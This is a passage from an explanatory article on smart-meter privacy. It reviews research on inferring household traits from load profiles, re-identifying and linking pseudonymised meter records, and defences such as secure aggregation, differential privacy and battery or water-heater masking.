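Hourly readings were almost as revealing as 15-minute ones. The MCC for identifying homes with more than two residents was 0.57 at 15 minutes and 0.54 at one hour. Most scores fell considerably as the interval between readings grew from two hours to one day, then levelled off. For heat pumps, apartments and large homes, the MCC dropped from about 0.65 at 15 minutes to about 0.36 at the coarsest resolutions, from moderate to weak on the researchers' scale. These figures come from XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors. It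 was the best classifier at fine resolutions, but two simpler ones did about as well at the coarsest.

A household therefore gains almost no protection from these predictions if its meter sends hourly instead of 15-minute readings. Daily readings help much more.

Weekly totals seem to protect households little more than daily readings do, but this may be due to the features used. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Socio-Demographic Characteristics from Load Profiles with Varying Time Granularities* by Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, lists the coarsest resolution at which each of the 35 features still works. On that list, fewer than half of the features work with daily readings, and only one, the week's total, works with weekly readings. Daily readings may contain little useful information beyond the total, or the features may miss useful patterns, such as one quiet day every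 week. Either way, the supplier needs the total for the bill, so coarser readings cannot remove that clue.

### Did the classifier recognise the homes?

The scores at fine resolutions may be too high because of how Radovanovic and colleagues chose their test data. They imagine an intruder who applies the classifier to new households. But according to their appendix, they set aside 10% of all weekly records for testing, and they don't mention keeping each home's weeks together. If they chose the weeks at random, a typical home had about five weeks in the test set and 47 in the data for training and tuning. As in the study by Wang, Pan and colleagues, the classifier could then score well partly by recognising homes.

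Results from the Irish trial give some reason to suspect that Radovanovic and colleagues' scores are too high. With half-hourly data and similar labels, Beckel and colleagues reached an MCC of only 0.34 for family homes and 0.18 for large homes. Radovanovic and colleagues attribute their higher scores to learning from a whole year instead of one fixed week. That may be right, but any overlap between training and test homes would also raise the scores.

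Overlap between the training and test homes would also exaggerate the benefit of coarser readings. A program can recognise a home much more easily from 672 readings than from one total, so the score could have dropped from 0.65 to 0.36 partly because the program no longer recognised the homes. The true score at 15 minutes might then be lower, and daily readings might protect households less than they appear to. Repeating the experiment with separate training and test homes would settle this.

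### Large homes and swimming pools

The researchers used SHAP values to find out which features mattered. These values measure how much a feature changes a prediction, averaged over all combinations of the other features. For large homes, the lowest reading of the working week was the most important feature at most resolutions. Large homes tend to have a higher background load, and this difference remains when readings are added together. If a large home constantly draws 300 watts and a small one 100 watts, they differ by 0.05 kWh in a quarter of an hour and 4.8 kWh in a day.

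A pool is easier to recognise from when its pump runs than from how much electricity the household uses in total. A one-kilowatt pump that runs from one to five in the morning raises 16 consecutive 15-minute readings at a time when most people are asleep. In a daily total it adds 4 kWh, which could also come from a day of baking and laundry. At coarse resolutions, the classifier had to rely on total or maximum consumption instead of timing.

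Radovanovic and colleagues conclude that dwelling size can be "reliably inferred" from coarse data, but an MCC of about 0.36 is too low to support that claim. They also show that precision and recall fell less for large homes than for pools. However, 69% of the homes were large, while only 27% had a pool. Even random guesses that a home was large would be right about 69% of the time, so precision had less room to fall.

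Coarser readings hide appliance use much sooner than household characteristics, so an interval long enough to hide when a family makes breakfast can still reveal the family's size. Radovanovic and colleagues cite research by Eibl and Engel in which detection got worse once the interval between readings exceeded half the time an appliance was on, which is 90 seconds for a kettle that boils for three minutes. At 15 minutes, little except lighting was still detectable.

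### What a utility loses

Collecting fewer readings limits what a utility can do, though it doesn't directly harm the household. In *Quantifying the Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Direct Load Control Programs*, Dong, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014) simulated a utility that controls 1,000 air conditioners of 2.5 kilowatts each. The utility switches some of them on or off slightly early so that their combined power follows a target that changes every five minutes.

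With a reading every minute from each air conditioner, the combined power stayed close to the target. With a reading every 30 minutes, the controller had to estimate the temperatures in between, and small unexpected changes made its estimates drift. The combined power then followed the target less closely, though still better than with no control. The rooms stayed within their normal temperature range in both cases, so the utility bore the cost of the errors, because it has to buy or sell the electricity it misjudged. But the controller needed readings from the air conditioners, not the whole home, so a household could take part without sending a more detailed load profile.

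### A few readings single out a home

Replacing names with codes does not change the readings themselves, which can work like a fingerprint. Voyez, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Unique in the Smart Grid*, measured how often this happens in a year of data from the French network operator Enedis. They call a home unique if no other home has the same series of readings over a given period:

uniqueness = number of homes with a series that nobody shares / number of homes

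A single reading almost never identified a home. Among about 25 million homes with daily readings, three consecutive days were enough to distinguish 90% from all the others, according to the paper's detailed results (its introduction gives five days). Among 2.5 million homes with half-hourly readings, five consecutive readings, covering two and a half hours, distinguished more than 90%.

When the researchers rounded daily readings to the nearest kWh, about 40% of the 25 million homes still had a unique series of readings over a week, because a week allows far more combinations than there are homes. If each day's use took one of 20 common values, for example, there would be 20^7, or 1.28 billion, possible series, about 50 for every home. Many homes still share a series because their use clusters around similar values.

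After half-hourly readings were rounded to the nearest kilowatt, only 0.5% of homes had a unique sequence of seven readings, though that is still about 12,500 homes. Average use was 725 watts, so data rounded this coarsely are nearly useless for many purposes.

To link a unique record to a named household, an intruder also needs some of that home's readings from another source, such as an energy app, a smart plug or the supplier's website, opened with a stolen password. Even a paper bill may be enough. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning* (Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye, 2024) cites earlier work that matched monthly totals to detailed records with almost perfect accuracy. A former flatmate who kept the December bill could find the one record with that total and then see the household's whole load profile.

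### New codes every week

To prevent this, some data holders give each home a new code every week. Nobody can then add up a month of readings to compare with a bill unless they can work out which weekly records belong to the same home.

Cretu and colleagues trained neural networks to do exactly that, with hourly readings from 5,139 British homes. The network turns a week of 168 readings into 32 numbers. During training it compares two weeks from one home with a week from another home, and calculates

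loss = max(0, distance within the home − distance to the other home + margin)

Suppose the two weeks from one home are 0.5 apart, the other home's week is 0.6 away, and the margin is 0.2. The loss is 0.1, so training adjusts the network to bring the first two closer and push the third away. At distances of 0.3 and 0.7, the loss is 0. After training, the program links each weekly record to the nearest record from another week.

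The network correctly linked 54.5% of homes from one week to the next, compared with 14.7% for the best earlier method and 0.02% for random guessing. It did almost as well on homes that were not in its training data, linking 52.2% of them. Among 67,309 homes, most of which were not in the training data, it linked 29.2%.

| Protection | Linked by electricity | Linked by electricity and gas |
|---|---|---|
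| New codes every week | 54.5% | 73.4% |
| Also rounded to two significant digits | 53.8% | 73.4% |
| Also rounded to one significant digit | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| New codes every two weeks | 73.6% | 84.8% |
| New codes every four weeks | 84.2% | 90.2% |

(The last two rows are averages over several periods. The same test with weekly codes gave 55.5% and 75.8%.)

An intruder has to make three correct links in a row to rebuild four weeks of a home's readings. Cretu and colleagues estimate the chance at 0.545^3, or about 16%. Their estimate treats the links as independent, but a home with regular habits is probably easy to recognise every week, so the share of homes with a fully rebuilt month could be higher than 16%.

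The experiment was limited to homes that appeared in both weeks and to data from one supplier, EDF. An intruder whose training data came from homes in another country might do worse. Accuracy also declined as the gap between the two weeks grew. The researchers did not identify any real person.

Changing a household's code every week protects it only partly and makes the data much less useful, because researchers cannot compare a home's energy use before and after it changes tariff. Rounding also removes useful detail. Rounding to one digit turns 0.2567 kWh into 0.3 kWh, which would hide an energy saving of a few per cent.

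### Precautions in a Swiss data release

In *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland*, Kaiser, Kreft and colleagues (2026) describe how they prepared 15-minute readings from 2,447 meters in the canton of Zurich for open publication. The readings cover 2023 and 2024. The researchers replaced all identifiers with random numbers and also looked for outside information that could be used to identify a home.

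One such clue is the date a building got solar panels. The researchers assumed that a meter had panels behind it if it fed more than 0.025 kWh into the grid in at least ten 15-minute periods, and they deleted all of that meter's data for the year in which this began. They also removed three meters whose installation date had appeared in another publication, and 33 with unusually distinctive loads or solar output.

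Customers can find their own record by comparing it with their bills or the utility's website. If all the flats in a building shared a building code, a resident who had found their own record could use the code to find their neighbours' records. The researchers therefore included building codes only for buildings with one home and for meters that do not serve a home, such as those for shared heat pumps.

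These precautions are sensible against curious neighbours and people who compare the data with public information. Someone who already has a few of a household's exact readings could still find it in the data, and each meter keeps the same code for up to two years. The release omits income and gender, which limits what an intruder could learn directly, but it includes the type of dwelling and major loads such as heat pumps and car chargers. Its main drawback for research is that nobody can use it to study how a household's habits change in the months after it gets solar panels.

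### Encryption does not stop the recipient

Encryption scrambles the readings so that only someone with the right key can read them. It protects well against eavesdroppers, costs little and does not reduce the quality of the data. But the supplier must have the key to prepare a bill. *Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning* (Yilmaz and Siraj, 2020) describes suppliers as "honest-but-curious", because they follow the technical rules but may examine or leak what they receive.

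In Sacramento, SMUD's analysts searched customers' hourly readings and passed their conclusions to the police. Encryption would not have prevented this, because the analysts were authorised to see the readings.

### Adding up many homes

A network operator needs the total for the street to know whether a cable is overloaded. Somebody has to add up the readings, and if a separate company does it, customers must trust that company instead of the supplier.

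The meters can avoid this by adding random numbers that cancel out. Suppose three homes use 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2 kWh, and their meters jointly generate the numbers +5, −3 and −2. After adding these, the meters send 5.4, −2.1 and −1.8. None of these figures reveals a home's use, but they add up to the correct total of 1.5 kWh. In practice, the meters would generate new random numbers for every reading.

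This protects households even from the company that adds up the readings, unless it cooperates with some of the homes. If two of the three homes disclose their random numbers, the company can calculate the third. The meters also have to agree on new numbers when a home joins or leaves, which Yilmaz and Siraj consider a practical drawback. Homomorphic encryption instead lets a computer add numbers without decrypting them, but Yilmaz and Siraj cite research that found it slow and demanding for meter networks.

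Totals are enough for planning a network or forecasting an area's demand, but not for personal advice or a time-of-use bill. They also make electricity theft harder to trace.

Two totals can also expose one home's reading. If an operator publishes a street's total and the total for its homes without solar panels, and only one home has panels, anyone can subtract the second total from the first to get that home's reading.

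### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published result. The rule is that for any possible set of results S,

Pr(result in S, with the home's data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in S, without the home's data)

and the same must be true with the two sides swapped. The home's data can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7. At ε = 8, which gave hardly any protection in the Faraday experiments, it is almost 3,000. The coin method for sensitive survey questions follows the same principle, and its threefold ratio corresponds to an ε of 1.1.

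Suppose an operator publishes the half-hourly total for 100 homes and counts at most 5 kWh from each. A common method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. The average size of the noise is

5 kWh / ε

so with ε = 1 it is 5 kWh.

A neighbour knows that 99 of the homes used 46 kWh in total, and wants to know whether the last one used 4 kWh to charge a car or used nothing. The published total is 52 kWh, so the noise must have been 2 kWh if the car was charging and 6 kWh if it was not. Noise of 2 kWh is e^((6 − 2) / 5), or 2.2, times as likely as noise of 6 kWh. If the neighbour had thought the chances were even, they should now put the chance that the car was charging at 69%.

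The same amount of noise distorts a group's total less when the group is larger. If homes use 0.5 kWh on average, noise of 5 kWh is 10% of the total for 100 homes and 0.1% for 10,000. For a single home, it is ten times the average reading.

Publishing results repeatedly is harder because each one reveals a little more. To keep ε at 1 for a whole day with the simplest accounting, the operator must divide it among 48 results, which raises the noise in each to 240 kWh. That is about 5% of the total for 10,000 homes, but almost five times the total for 100. Better accounting reduces the noise, but the noise still grows with the length of the record. Voyez and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using differential privacy for meters that never stop recording.

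In this form, the method protects people from everyone who reads the published results, but not from the operator. Each meter could instead add noise before it sends a reading. With the same amount of noise in every half-hourly reading, the monthly total for a home that used 720 kWh would typically be off by about 270 kWh, so the meter would have to send an accurate total separately for the bill.

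### Hiding behind a battery or a water heater

A household can also change what the meter measures. A battery can charge when the occupants use little electricity and discharge when they use a lot, which makes the load profile look flatter. This protects the household against the supplier, the police and anyone else who obtains the readings, without requiring their cooperation.

Chen and colleagues found that ordinary batteries were too small to hide whether anyone was home. A 6-kWh battery ran out during busy periods, when it was needed. At the prices of the time, it would have cost $708 a year and raised an average American electricity bill by about half. The battery also lost at least 20% of the energy it stored.

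Their alternative was an electric water heater, which many homes already have. Whenever the home's power use falls below a chosen level, the heater makes up the difference. At a level of 1,000 watts, for example, it draws 700 watts when everything else draws 300. While the occupants are out, it also reproduces bursts of activity recorded earlier at a similar time of day. The heater uses no more energy than before, and in the simulation the hot water never ran out.

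The researchers simulated this with data from one home and a standard 189-litre tank. It worked well against some detection programs and poorly against another:

| Detection program | MCC without the disguise | MCC with the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 0.44 | 0.045 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.51 | 0.081 |
| Support vector machine | about 0.38 | 0.259 |

A fourth program detected absence better when the tanks were larger, because the heater simulated so much activity in the empty home that unusually high consumption became a sign that nobody was there.

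The system creates its own privacy risk, because it used the occupants' phones to track when they were out. It also suits only some homes. Yilmaz and Siraj cite a survey in which 41% of American families had electric water heaters. They also point out that flattening a home's consumption conflicts with programmes that pay people to use less at busy times. They propose software that adds carefully chosen noise to the readings while preserving the total for the bill. This needs no battery or tank, but the utility has to accept altered readings, and the noise does not hide the home's consumption from a sensor on the power line itself.

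### A battery that imitates appliances

Zhang and Mustafa used machine learning to control a battery that disguises a home's meter readings. Their program has a library of ten patterns recorded from real appliances. It can charge the battery in one of these patterns, which adds a false appliance to the readings, or discharge it in the same pattern, which removes a similar amount of power. During training, a separate neural network tried to reconstruct the original readings from the disguised ones, and the program received a reward when the reconstruction was poor. Training did not include the disaggregation programs later used to test the disguise.

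The researchers then tested the disguise against six such programs. On the main British test day, the average F1 score for detecting appliances fell 79%, from 0.77 to 0.16. It fell 80% in an American home, and between 32% and 94% on other days and in other homes. A battery that charged and discharged at random reduced F1 by only 7%, so the protection depended heavily on the choice of patterns.

Good protection required a battery of about eight kWh. A two-kWh battery reduced F1 by only 33%. The battery also charged when electricity was cheap and discharged when it was expensive, and on the main test day this saved more money than the wear on the battery cost. A household that already owns a suitable battery might therefore get the protection for free. The supplier can no longer give advice about appliances, because some of those it detects do not exist.

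All six programs were trained on undisguised readings. An intruder who knew about the defence could train a program on disguised readings, and it might learn to recognise the ten patterns. Zhang and Mustafa did not test this, but they call it an important next step.

They also tested only whether programs could detect appliances, not whether the programs could infer household size or income. A battery eventually returns most of the energy it stores, and the water heater only shifts its electricity use to other times, so neither has much effect on a home's weekly total. In the Austrian homes, that total alone allowed weak predictions about the dwelling and its residents.
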